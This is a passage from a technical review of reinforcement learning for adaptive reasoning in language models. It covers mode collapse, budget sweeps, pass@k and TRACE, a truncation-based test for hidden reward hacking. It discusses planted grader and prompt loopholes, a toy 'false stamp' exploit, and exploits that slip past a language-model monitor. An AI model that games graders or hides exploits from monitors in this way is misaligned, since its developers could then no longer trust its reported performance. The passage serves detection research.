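If the policy has a single p for all questions, only the average matters and it learns to think every time. This is the best fixed schedule and doesn't involve gaming. If the policy has a separate p for each question type, it learns the adaptive policy. A neural network falls between these cases because it can distinguish questions but shares most of its parameters across them.

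The factor p(1 − p) also makes collapse hard to reverse. At p = 0.5 the step for the shared choice is 0.10, but at p = 0.01 or 0.99 it is only 0.004. Sampling adds to the difficulty because, when one mode has a probability of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts don't contain it and can't be used to compare the two modes.

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoning model that starts at such an extreme. Before training, it almost never answered directly, so under ordinary GRPO it had no direct answers to learn from and never adopted that mode. They solved this by making the model answer directly in half of its attempts at each question and reason first in the other half.

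### Three ways to prevent collapse

AutoThink rewards a correct answer with 1 point if the model thinks first and 2 points if it doesn't. A wrong answer gets 0 points with thinking and −1 without. If the model's accuracy is q_T with thinking and q_N without, thinking has the higher expected reward when q_T is greater than 3q_N − 1. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% with thinking and 37.5% without on five mathematics benchmarks, which gives expected rewards of 0.49 and 0.13. On MATH, the easiest of the five, answering without thinking would have the higher expected reward (1.11 against 0.83). These are test results rather than training rewards, but they suggest that if the model thought with the same probability on every question, training would raise that probability.

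Tu and colleagues observed that the model quickly learned to think on every question under this reward. When they added a reward for brevity, it collapsed to never thinking. To prevent this, they reduced the reward for whichever mode exceeded half of the training batch. If 80% of responses use thinking, a correct thinking response earns 0.4 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −0.6 instead of 0. They removed this adjustment in the second stage, and the mix of modes fluctuated without collapsing.

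Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained models to answer questions about documents and charts. Under ordinary GRPO, the models again collapsed, this time to never thinking. The paper attributes the collapse to GRPO dividing each response's update by its length, which gives the tokens of short responses more weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because the division magnifies updates from short responses that fail as well as those that succeed. If each mode has a fixed length, the division changes the size of the average step on a given question but not its direction.

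Their method rewards the entropy of the mode choice early in training and penalises it later. With H as the entropy of the choice, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the central term is

(1 − α)H + α(1 − H),

where α rises from about 0.02 to nearly 1 over the run. A weight based mainly on which mode answers more accurately multiplies this term. The table compares the schedule with rewarding only high or only low entropy throughout. ChartQA is the easier benchmark, and OCR-Reasoning tests harder reasoning about text in images.

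| Training | ChartQA accuracy | ChartQA thinking share | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | OCR-Reasoning thinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| High entropy throughout | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| Low entropy throughout | 87.8% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| High, then low | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

The collapsed model lost almost nothing on ChartQA, so a tester who used only that benchmark would have missed the harm. The high-entropy model avoided collapse but thought more often on the easier benchmark than on the harder one.

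A third approach sets a separate length limit for each mode. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026; not the AutoThink paper with the same main title) first tried letting the model choose between short and long reasoning on Countdown, a number puzzle. In every configuration, the model collapsed to a single mode within 30 to 50 steps. It always chose long reasoning when short reasoning earned no extra reward, and always chose short reasoning when the extra reward was too large.

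In this case, collapsing to one mode did little harm because there was almost nothing to gain by choosing between modes. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and allowing more tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it failed.

They then moved to competition mathematics, with three modes called NoThink, Short and Long. NoThink had a cap of 1,024 tokens, Short had a cap of 3,000, and Long had none beyond the overall context limit. An answer past its mode's cap counted as wrong. They also added a balance term to the advantage:

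β(1/3 − f),

where f is the share of responses using that mode. The term could only help correct responses and only penalise wrong ones. Over three training runs, the final shares averaged 20% NoThink, 32% Short and 47% Long. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, average length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy went from 79.6% to 78.2%.

### Selective or merely mixed

A balance penalty can keep both modes in use without making the model choose well between them. In the running example, a bonus of 0.40 for answering directly would cancel the average advantage of thinking. A policy with a single p could then stay at 50%, which is the shuffled policy, with a proxy reward of 0.65 before the bonus. With a separate p for each type of question, the same bonus makes the advantage of thinking −0.50 on easy questions and +0.50 on hard ones, so the policy becomes adaptive and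 earns 0.90. Both policies think on half of the questions because the penalty controls only the overall share. Selectivity depends on whether the model can recognise which questions benefit from thinking.

Before training their model, Tu and colleagues found that adding an ellipsis to the prompt made it skip thinking on some questions, but at about the same rate at all eight difficulty levels. After training, it skipped thinking less often on harder questions.

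A useful baseline is a coin toss that uses each mode as often as the model does. If the model thinks on a share f of questions, the baseline's accuracy is

f × (accuracy when always thinking) + (1 − f) × (accuracy when never thinking).

Wang and colleagues report that their trained model scored 26.1% on OCR-Reasoning when forced to think, 21.7% when forced not to, and 26.5% when it chose for itself. Thinking at random 61.9% of the time would score 24.4%, about two points less than the model's own choices. Choosing therefore seems to help, but it beats always thinking by only 0.4 points, so its main benefit is saving tokens.

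Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) show a clear contrast between a mixed model and a selective one in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate examples of both modes, then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to think. The table gives accuracy, with the share of direct answers in brackets. The coin-toss row is calculated from the supervised model's shares and the accuracies in the first two rows.

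| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 90.6% (0%) | 65.6% (0%) | 59.3% (0%) |
| Never thinking | 75.1% (100%) | 25.5% (100%) | 20.2% (100%) |
| Supervised only | 86.3% (45.2%) | 50.9% (42.5%) | 44.2% (40.4%) |
| Coin toss at the same shares | 83.6% | 48.6% | 43.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.4% (77.6%) | 69.2% (12.5%) | 64.6% (9.6%) |

The supervised model used both modes in similar proportions everywhere and did only slightly better than a coin toss. After reinforcement learning, the share of direct answers ranged from 77.6% on the easier set to 9.6% on the hardest. Within MATH-500, thinking also became more common as difficulty rose. The training may also have improved the answers within each mode, so we can't credit the whole accuracy gain to the choice of mode.

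Xu and colleagues also varied the update's weight on the token that selects the mode. At the ordinary weight, the mix of modes hardly changed during training, because that token is only one among thousands. At ten times that weight, the model learned to choose modes selectively and stably. A steady mix may therefore mean only that training has barely affected the choice of mode.

The best evidence of the three-mode model's selectivity comes from difficulty ratings not used in its training. On MATH-500, it used NoThink most often at the easiest level and Long most often at the hardest. Kassenaar and colleagues also compared it with models trained to use only one mode. Interpolating between those models would have taken 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy. Choosing randomly between two fixed modes gives the same result as interpolating, so the three-mode model did better than random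 mixing.

It is unclear how much this result depends on the balance term. For the last 30 of the 90 training steps, every correct answer earned 1 regardless of mode. Long, which had no cap of its own, was then at no disadvantage, so the reward alone gave the policy no incentive to keep using the shorter modes. According to the paper, the balance term helped maintain the split during this phase, but it also faded to zero by step 85. The term may also have contributed to the sorting by difficulty, because it rewarded underused modes only for correct answers, and short responses are more often correct on easy questions.

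### The effect of the questions and the bonus

The same model can look collapsed on one set of questions and selective on another. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered directly on 99.6% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but on only 6.3% of AIME problems. Its GSM8K accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 87.9% for the original model with thinking, so it was sensible to answer almost all of these easy problems directly.

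They also varied the bonus δ for direct answers on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Bonus δ | Direct answers, GSM8K | Direct answers, MATH-500 | Direct answers, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | 26.7% |

With no bonus, the model's use of direct answers differed by 70 points between the easiest and hardest sets. At δ = 0.1 the difference was 8 points, and accuracy on the hardest set had fallen. The training rule favours a direct answer when its accuracy plus δ exceeds both the accuracy of thinking and the original model's accuracy. This is true even when both modes always fail, since 0 + δ is greater than 0. The bonus therefore encourages the model to skip thinking on problems it fails either way, as well as on easy ones, which probably explains part of the shift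 on AIME.

### One behaviour under two labels

All these measurements depend on the label describing what the model does, and it does not always do so. Gan and colleagues found that AutoThink's first-stage "direct" answers were almost as long as its thinking answers. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the loophole, and their results for the final model also point to it. Before training, a prompt that suppressed thinking gave 15.8% accuracy on AIME 2024 with an average of 5,793 tokens. After training, forcing the model to skip its thinking section gave 32.7% with 8,668 tokens, compared with 35.0% and 9,862 tokens under the standard prompt. The two prompts for skipping thinking were not identical, but the "direct" responses had become much more like ordinary reasoning.

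Reasoning can move into the direct mode even when choosing the direct label earns no extra reward. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the improvement in models trained entirely in the direct mode to reasoning that had previously belonged to the thinking mode. A model can therefore split its responses evenly between the two labels while behaving the same way under both. In Kassenaar and colleagues' failed Countdown experiment, responses labelled "short" averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those labelled "long". A tester can check for this by forcing each mode on the same questions and comparing the lengths and accuracies of the responses.

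### When every attempt earns the maximum

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task reward has no effect on the update. Groups in which every attempt earns the maximum reward become more common as a model learns. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, all 16 succeed with probability q¹⁶, which is 19% at q = 0.9 and 85% at q = 0.99. A group in which every attempt fails also gives no task-reward gradient, so the lack of a gradient alone doesn't distinguish mastery from complete failure.

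A small length penalty restores a gradient, but it can become too strong. Kassenaar and colleagues attribute this to dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight correct answers receive 0.99 and eight slightly longer correct answers receive 0.98. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with eight correct answers at 1 and eight wrong answers at 0 has the same advantages, so a trivial difference in length has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong. Kassenaar and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

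DAPO discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong. But Wang and colleagues kept the all-correct groups because the mix of modes within them still provides information about when thinking is unnecessary.

Maximum reward can preserve an exploit as easily as an honest solution. In the running example, once the policy uses the false stamp in all 16 attempts at a hard question, every attempt earns 1.00, so the task reward does not push the policy away from the exploit. Without a penalty for checks, the same would be true of a group that mixed stamped and honest answers, since all of them would earn 1.

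## Budget sweeps

Saturation measures describe a policy at one cap. In a budget sweep, the tester repeats the measurement at several caps, keeping the questions and everything else fixed. At each cap, the tester records both proxy success and actual spending, because a policy may leave part of its budget unused.

A tester can lower the budget cap, with or without announcing it to the policy, or train a new policy at each cap. An unannounced cap shows how much the policy's success depends on the amount it uses. An announced cap shows whether the policy can change its plan to suit the budget. Retraining shows what the training setup rewards at each budget, but not how any one policy would respond to a change in budget.

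In the question-answering example, these methods give different results at a cap of two checks. If the adaptive policy doesn't know about the cap, it uses both checks on every hard question and fails, averaging 1.5 checks per question overall. A policy that knew the cap could skip the checks on hard questions and get the same 50% right with an average of 0.5. If a developer trained a new policy at this cap, honest work on hard questions would always fail, and so would rewriting the grader's record, which takes three checks. Only the false stamp would earn a reward on those questions. Training at a tight cap could therefore produce gaming even if training at a generous cap produced honest work.

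### The five policies at caps 0 to 4

The table gives proxy success, with the mean number of checks per question in brackets. The caps on checks are unannounced, and a policy that runs out must answer with the information it has.

| Policy | Cap 0 | Cap 1 | Cap 2 | Cap 3 | Cap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0% (0) | 50% (1) | 50% (1.5) | 100% (2) | 100% (2) |
| Constant | 0% (0) | 50% (1) | 50% (2) | 100% (3) | 100% (4) |
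| Shuffled | 0% (0) | 50% (1) | 50% (1.5) | 75% (2) | 75% (2) |
| Cheap exploit | 50% (0) | 100% (0.5) | 100% (0.5) | 100% (0.5) | 100% (0.5) |
| Costly exploit | 0% (0) | 50% (1) | 50% (1.5) | 100% (2) | 100% (2) |

The sweep exposes the exploit that passes half of the questions at a cap of 0. Real models can answer some questions without looking anything up, so passing at a cap of 0 isn't proof of cheating. The pattern across questions is stronger evidence, because this exploit passes every hard question and fails every easy one.

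The adaptive and constant policies have the same success at every cap, but the adaptive policy's spending levels off at 2 checks while the constant policy's keeps rising. A plateau in spending is a good sign only if success is also high. The controller that Xia and colleagues trained without a penalty for unused budget also levelled off, because it gave up early.

The adaptive policy and the costly exploit match at every cap, in both success and spending, so the sweep can't tell them apart.

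### Baselines with the same average spending

Testing whether a policy puts its checks where they help requires a baseline that runs the same average number of checks regardless of the question. At a cap of 4, the adaptive policy averages two checks per question. A constant policy that runs two checks on every question gets only 50% right, because easy questions don't need the second check and hard ones need more than two.

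A shuffled allocation is a stricter baseline. The tester records how many checks the policy used on each question, randomly reassigns those numbers among the questions, and reruns the policy, forcing it to use the assigned number of checks. In the example, this turns the adaptive policy into the shuffled policy, which has a 75% success rate. The adaptive policy's rate is 100%, and the 25-point difference comes entirely from matching checks to questions. At caps of 1 and 2, the difference is zero because no allocation within those caps can solve a hard question.

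Both exploits also beat their shuffled allocations by 25 points. The arithmetic for the higher-budget exploit is the same as for the adaptive policy. The lower-budget exploit gives each question either zero checks or one, and shuffling leaves half of the easy questions without the check they need. The baseline therefore tests whether a policy allocates its budget well for earning reward, which an exploit can do.

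### A search agent trained on several budgets

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They wanted a single policy, which they call AnySearch, to work under any cap on searches that the prompt might state. Training had two phases:

- For 100 steps, the cap fell from 5 to 1, with 20 steps at each level. A counter showed the searches used and remaining, and the prompt told the model to consider whether it had enough information and whether another search was worthwhile.
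- For the next 400 steps, the model received neither the counter nor those instructions, only the total at the start. The training code drew caps at random and favoured those with the lowest accuracy, so a cap of 1 came up about 29% of the time and a cap of 5 about 12%.

The reward included a bonus, given only to correct answers, for leaving budget unused. The bonus's main factor was (B − used)/B, where B is the cap. Another factor compared each attempt with the correct attempt at the same question that used the least budget. The bonus had less weight on questions the model often got wrong.

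On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 38% at a cap of 3, 40% at 5 and 42% at 8. Search-R1, the strongest baseline there, levelled off at around 37%. Caps of 6 to 8 were outside the training range, and Sun and colleagues take the continued rise as a sign that the policy had learned to allocate searches in proportion to its budget. The rise from 40% to 42% is only two or three questions, but they also report rising curves on two larger benchmarks.

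The spending figures don't support the claim about proportion. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and the number of correct answers per search, and dividing one by the other gives the average number of searches per question. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a larger set of multi-step questions:

| Cap | AnySearch accuracy | AnySearch searches | Search-R1 accuracy | Search-R1 searches |
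|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 1.27 | 36.5% | 1.51 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 1.17 | 37.2% | 1.73 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 1.12 | 37.5% | 1.77 |

When AnySearch's search cap rose from 4 to 6, accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four multi-step benchmarks. The average number of searches fell slightly in 11 of them and stayed between 1.06 and 1.27 in all 12, so more searching can't explain the gains. The policy may have moved searches from easy questions to hard ones, or the larger number in the prompt may have affected its answers in some other way.

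A shuffled allocation could distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't include a constant policy of one search per question, which would use almost as many searches as AnySearch. AnySearch answered more questions correctly than Search-R1 with fewer searches, but that could be due to better allocation, better queries, or better use of the results.

A cap on searches doesn't limit reasoning, so a policy could make fewer searches by writing more. The token counts suggest that AnySearch didn't do this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its Llama version wrote an average of 431 tokens per question, excluding retrieved documents, compared with 688 for Search-R1.

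Sun and colleagues also checked for early quitting, which a bonus for saving budget can cause. They compared AnySearch with a control policy trained without the bonus on the roughly 12,000 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, with a cap of 5 searches. AnySearch failed 77 questions that the control answered correctly, and it still had searches left on 41 of them. It also answered 417 questions that the control missed. Comparing policies question by question is a good test for budget gaming, and there was little sign of it here. The test can't detect quitting on questions that the control also failed, some of which a more persistent policy might have solved, and it covers only one model at one cap.

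In another comparison, Sun and colleagues gave the finished policy its counter back, and its accuracy hardly changed. They infer that the policy keeps an internal record of its remaining budget. A simpler explanation is that it may count its earlier searches, which are all in its context, and compare them with the total stated in the prompt. It also rarely needs to know how many searches remain, since it uses only about 1.2 per question. A policy trained with the counter in both phases did noticeably worse without it, especially at low caps. A tester who changes how the budget appears in the prompt can therefore mistake the policy's unfamiliarity with the new format for poor allocation.

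### Training a new model at each limit

When a developer retrains at each budget, the result depends on how the limit compares with the difficulty of the problem. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this as a ratio,

ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the token limit and T is the number of tokens that the model needs, before training, to reach its first correct solution. A limit of 1,500 tokens gives a relative budget of 1.5 for a problem that takes 1,000 tokens on average, and 0.5 for one that takes 3,000.

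The theory assumes a reward of H − T + 1 for a solution within the limit and 0 otherwise, so earlier solutions earn more. It then asks how often an attempt scores well above the model's average, because training needs such attempts to reinforce. The answer falls into three regimes:

- When ξ is far below 1, such attempts become vanishingly rare, and the number of samples that training needs grows without bound.
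- When ξ is around 1, they are common and training is most efficient.
- When ξ is far above 1, they remain common, but nearly every attempt succeeds and each update brings less improvement.

The ratio also changes during training. As a model learns to reach solutions sooner, E[T] falls, and a fixed limit becomes more generous.

To check the theory, Wachi and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 20 problems from two mathematics sets and calculated the reward each solution would have earned under different limits. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the learning signal was negligible below a ratio of about 0.8, and the variance of the reward was greatest between 1.5 and 1.8. As a second check, they trained separate models at each limit. Accuracy was close to zero at low ratios, rose sharply as the ratio approached 1, and levelled off beyond about 1.5.

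A policy that fails or gives up after training at a tight limit may therefore have had too few successes to learn from, rather than having learned to quit because quitting increases its reward. The same cap can also put different questions in different regimes. In the running example, a cap of 2 gives a ratio of 2 for easy questions and 0.67 for hard ones, so the tester should plot them separately. The false stamp needs no checks, so every cap is ample for a policy that has learned to use it.

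The ratio of 1.5 to 2 that Wachi and colleagues recommend is less general than it looks. They estimated difficulty from the average length of correct solutions, with a maximum of 1,024 tokens, which leaves out failed attempts and makes hard problems look easier than they are. They also do not settle the case of a plain reward of 1 or 0, which many developers use. The variance of that reward is q(1 − q), where q is the chance of success, and it peaks at q = 0.5. If every attempt would eventually succeed, q is 0.5 when the limit equals the median solution length. Solution lengths usually have a long upper tail, which puts the median a little below the mean, so the variance would peak when the ratio of the limit to the mean length is slightly below 1.

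### Higher spending under the same label

Training a model in its direct mode can raise accuracy by lengthening its responses if nothing enforces a token limit, even if the developer thinks of that mode as a limit on effort. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained in direct mode improved from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems, while its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode, with responses of roughly 16,000 to 18,000 tokens.

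To test whether the gain came from the return of thinking, the researchers altered the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. Using only the original model, they identified an eight-dimensional component of the activations that differs between its two modes. As the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced this component at almost every layer with the values that the original model produced on the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain. Responses also shrank from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Replacing a random component of the same size had almost no effect, and replacing one chosen for its high variance removed 22% of the gain.

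Another experiment multiplied the changes that training had made to the model's weights. The highest accuracy was 72%, with responses averaging 19,200 tokens. Both figures are close to those of the original model's thinking mode, but the accuracy is no higher. Multiplying the changes further made most responses hit the 32,768-token limit, and accuracy fell.

These experiments are good evidence that much of the gain came from reasoning the model could already do. Because they all used the same token limit, they don't show how the trained and original models would compare if their responses were equally long. A rough estimate is possible because the researchers also pushed the original model towards its thinking mode without training, by adding a vector to its activations. It then scored 28.9% when responses averaged 6,200 tokens and 46.7% when they averaged 9,200. Interpolating to 7,200 tokens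 gives about 35%, which would account for roughly two thirds of the improvement from 17% to 43%. The remaining 8 points are within the uncertainty, since the estimate uses one response per problem.

A proper sweep would cap both models at the same series of token limits, including some near the original 2,700. If the trained model's lead vanished at low limits, that would mean the training had mainly taught it to use more tokens. This would count as budget gaming if the designer wanted the direct mode to keep using few tokens.

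### Sweeping the number of attempts

Researchers have also varied the number of attempts at each problem to test whether reinforcement learning adds ability. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its pass@1 improves from 5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the original model would solve about 96% of such problems, and the trained one only 50%.

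Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found curves that cross in this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

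Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more frequent without teaching the models to solve new problems. When they raised a trained model's sampling randomness until its entropy matched the starting model's, the trained model still fell behind at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning stayed well above its starting model throughout, so further training doesn't always cause the crossing. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning could overtake the starting model.

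The main objection is that lucky guesses become more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts each. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after excluding one ambiguous case. They found the same crossing in programming, where a guess is much less likely to pass every test.

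*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that flawed solutions inflate ordinary pass@k. It repeats the comparison with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and the paper reports results requiring one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. This judge can check far more answers than a person can, but it makes errors, and a few wrong approvals could matter when there are hundreds of attempts per problem. The hand checks are more trustworthy but cover only a few dozen problems. They make it unlikely that guessing explains all of the starting models' success, but how much it explains on the full benchmarks remains uncertain.

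The trained models in this dispute gave correct answers more often, which was what their reward measured, so a fall in pass@k is not a sign of reward gaming. Pass@k can also hide poor allocation. In the running example, the shuffled policy gets 75% of questions right with one attempt and about 97% with four, nearly as good as the adaptive policy. If the flawed grader decides which answers are correct, both exploits score 100% for every k.

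### How a sweep can mislead

An honest policy can fail at an unfamiliar cap. Suppose the constant policy has always received four check results before answering. At a cap of 3, its fourth check returns an error, and it may repeat that check until the episode ends without answering. Its success would then be zero at every cap below 4, and it would look worse than the exploit, which needs few checks and would still work. The tester can reduce this risk by announcing the cap and asking for a final answer when the checks run out. Marking which caps the training covered also helps.

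Caps above the training range are an easier test than caps below it. AnySearch averaged fewer than 1.3 searches per question at caps of 4 to 6, so a cap of 8 would rarely have constrained it.

A policy trained on many budgets may also learn to follow the stated number without reading the task. Suppose a policy runs exactly as many checks as the prompt allows. From caps 0 to 4, it succeeds as often as the adaptive policy, and because it runs more checks at higher caps, it could be mistaken for being budget-aware. If caps 1 to 4 are equally common, the mutual information between its state and its number of checks is 2 bits, all of it from the stated budget. Within any one cap, the question provides no information about how many checks this policy runs, whereas for the adaptive policy at a cap of 4, the question provides 1 bit.

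Raising the stated budget from 3 to 4 also distinguishes the two policies, because no question needs a fourth check. The adaptive policy runs as many checks as before, while the policy that follows the stated budget runs an extra check on every question. AnySearch does well on a similar comparison, since its average number of searches hardly changed between caps of 4 and 6. The exploit that rewrites the record would do equally well, because it takes three checks whether the prompt allows three or four.

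## Cutting the reasoning short

A budget sweep limits the resources a policy can use while it works. A tester can also let a language model finish, cut its written reasoning partway through, and have it answer from what remains. If an answer based on only the first tenth of the reasoning still earns the reward, the model didn't need the rest to earn it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this procedure, called early answering, to check whether a model's reasoning affects its answers. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and counted how often the answer it then gave matched its final one. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60%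 of the time.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned early answering into TRACE, a test meant to catch reward gaming that the written reasoning conceals. In one example, a question about a horse earning carrots on a chessboard began with the number 0, which looked like a question number but was the correct answer. The model's reasoning arrived at 2 carrots, added a sentence of doubt, and concluded that the answer was 0.

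### The argument and the algorithm

TRACE relies on a short argument:

1. Exploiting a loophole takes less work than doing the task.
2. A model that does less work has what it needs to collect the reward earlier in its reasoning.
3. If we plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept, the curve for an exploiting response therefore rises sooner and has a larger area under it.

To score a response, the tester keeps the first part of its reasoning, adds the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, and lets the model complete the answer. In mathematics, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and took the share that earned the proxy reward. In programming, they generated one answer and took the share of test cases it passed, or 1 if it triggered the loophole. If V(f) is the average proxy reward when the model keeps a fraction f of its reasoning, the score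 is

TRACE = ∫₀¹ V(f) df.

Lanham and colleagues measured agreement with the final answer, while TRACE measures reward. The two measures can diverge when a flawed grader accepts many answers, because an exploiting model may give a different answer at every cut and pass each time.

Here is an invented example with cuts at every quarter of the reasoning and five answers at each.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
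|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Exploiting response | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines. For the honest response, this gives 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1/2) = 0.325.

The tester also needs a threshold. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, assuming that it doesn't exploit anything yet. That model mostly solves the easiest problems, which need little reasoning, so its average should be high for a model that doesn't exploit. If the trained model solves harder problems with even less of its reasoning, they classify its responses as exploits.

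### Planted loopholes in mathematics and programming

To test TRACE, they planted loopholes in two places:

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer precedes the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | The prompt includes the solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the keyword "else" passes |

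They trained models with each loophole, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, until each earned more reward than a similar model trained without the loophole. They then labelled individual responses with a counterfactual test. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted the response as an exploit if the model then failed. For a loophole in the grader, they regraded the same response with the flaw removed.

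For comparison, a separate language model, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming, read each response and judged whether it was genuine. The results use F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that are exploits) and recall R (the share of exploits that the test flags) as 2PR/(P + R).

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints answered questions with and without them. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8 and exceeded the monitor's.

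F1 is easy to misread because a test that flags everything can score well. If half of the responses are exploits, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.67, so the monitor's 0.7 in mathematics may show little ability to detect exploits. TRACE's 0.6 in programming would be no better than flagging everything if at least 43% of the responses were exploits. Flagging everything could match the result near 1.0 only if nearly every response were an exploit.

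The monitor did especially badly on the grader that accepted negative numbers. In one response, the reasoning arrived at 22 and the model answered −22, so little in the text looked suspicious. TRACE caught such cases because the model also gave negative answers when its reasoning was cut off early.

Simpler signs of effort didn't distinguish exploiting training runs from honest ones. Reasoning length changed in much the same way in both, and so did divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how far training has moved a policy. An exploiting model can still write a full-length solution that it doesn't need. The TRACE score, by contrast, rose when exploitation began and stayed flat in the honest run.

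One objection to the experiments with hints is that the hint is still in the prompt when the tester forces an early answer. A model that ignored the hint while reasoning might copy it when it has nothing else to go on. This objection is somewhat weaker because the honest models, given the same prompts, generally earned the reward only near the end of their reasoning, so the disguised hint alone didn't produce high scores.

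Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried using the scores to find a loophole. They sorted the responses into two clusters by score alone and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the hint at the start of the questions, but they had already told it in the prompt that exploits typically had hints at the beginning. The clustering may well have separated the responses correctly, particularly as clusters based on the monitor's labels didn't reveal the loophole. But the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

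### Honest answers that come early

In the question-answering example, we can apply TRACE by stopping each policy after every check and forcing an answer. Suppose that each check takes up an equal share of the reasoning. For the cheap exploit, suppose that it writes a few lines on hard questions before attaching its false stamp, and that a forced answer carries the stamp too. These are the average scores for answers that pass the grader:

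| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions | All passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Constant | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Shuffled | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Cheap exploit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Costly exploit | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If training started from the shuffled policy, the threshold would be 0.50. TRACE would then correctly flag the exploit that needs little reasoning, but it would also flag the constant policy, which is not an exploit, and miss the exploit that needs more reasoning.

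The constant policy scores highly because it keeps running checks on easy questions after the first one has solved them. Reasoning models can similarly keep checking an answer they have already found, which researchers call overthinking. If reinforcement learning encourages this habit, scores rise on every kind of question. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring the rise on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold to match, though they didn't try it. In the example, this would raise the threshold to 0.63, which would no longer flag the constant policy but would still catch the low-effort exploit.

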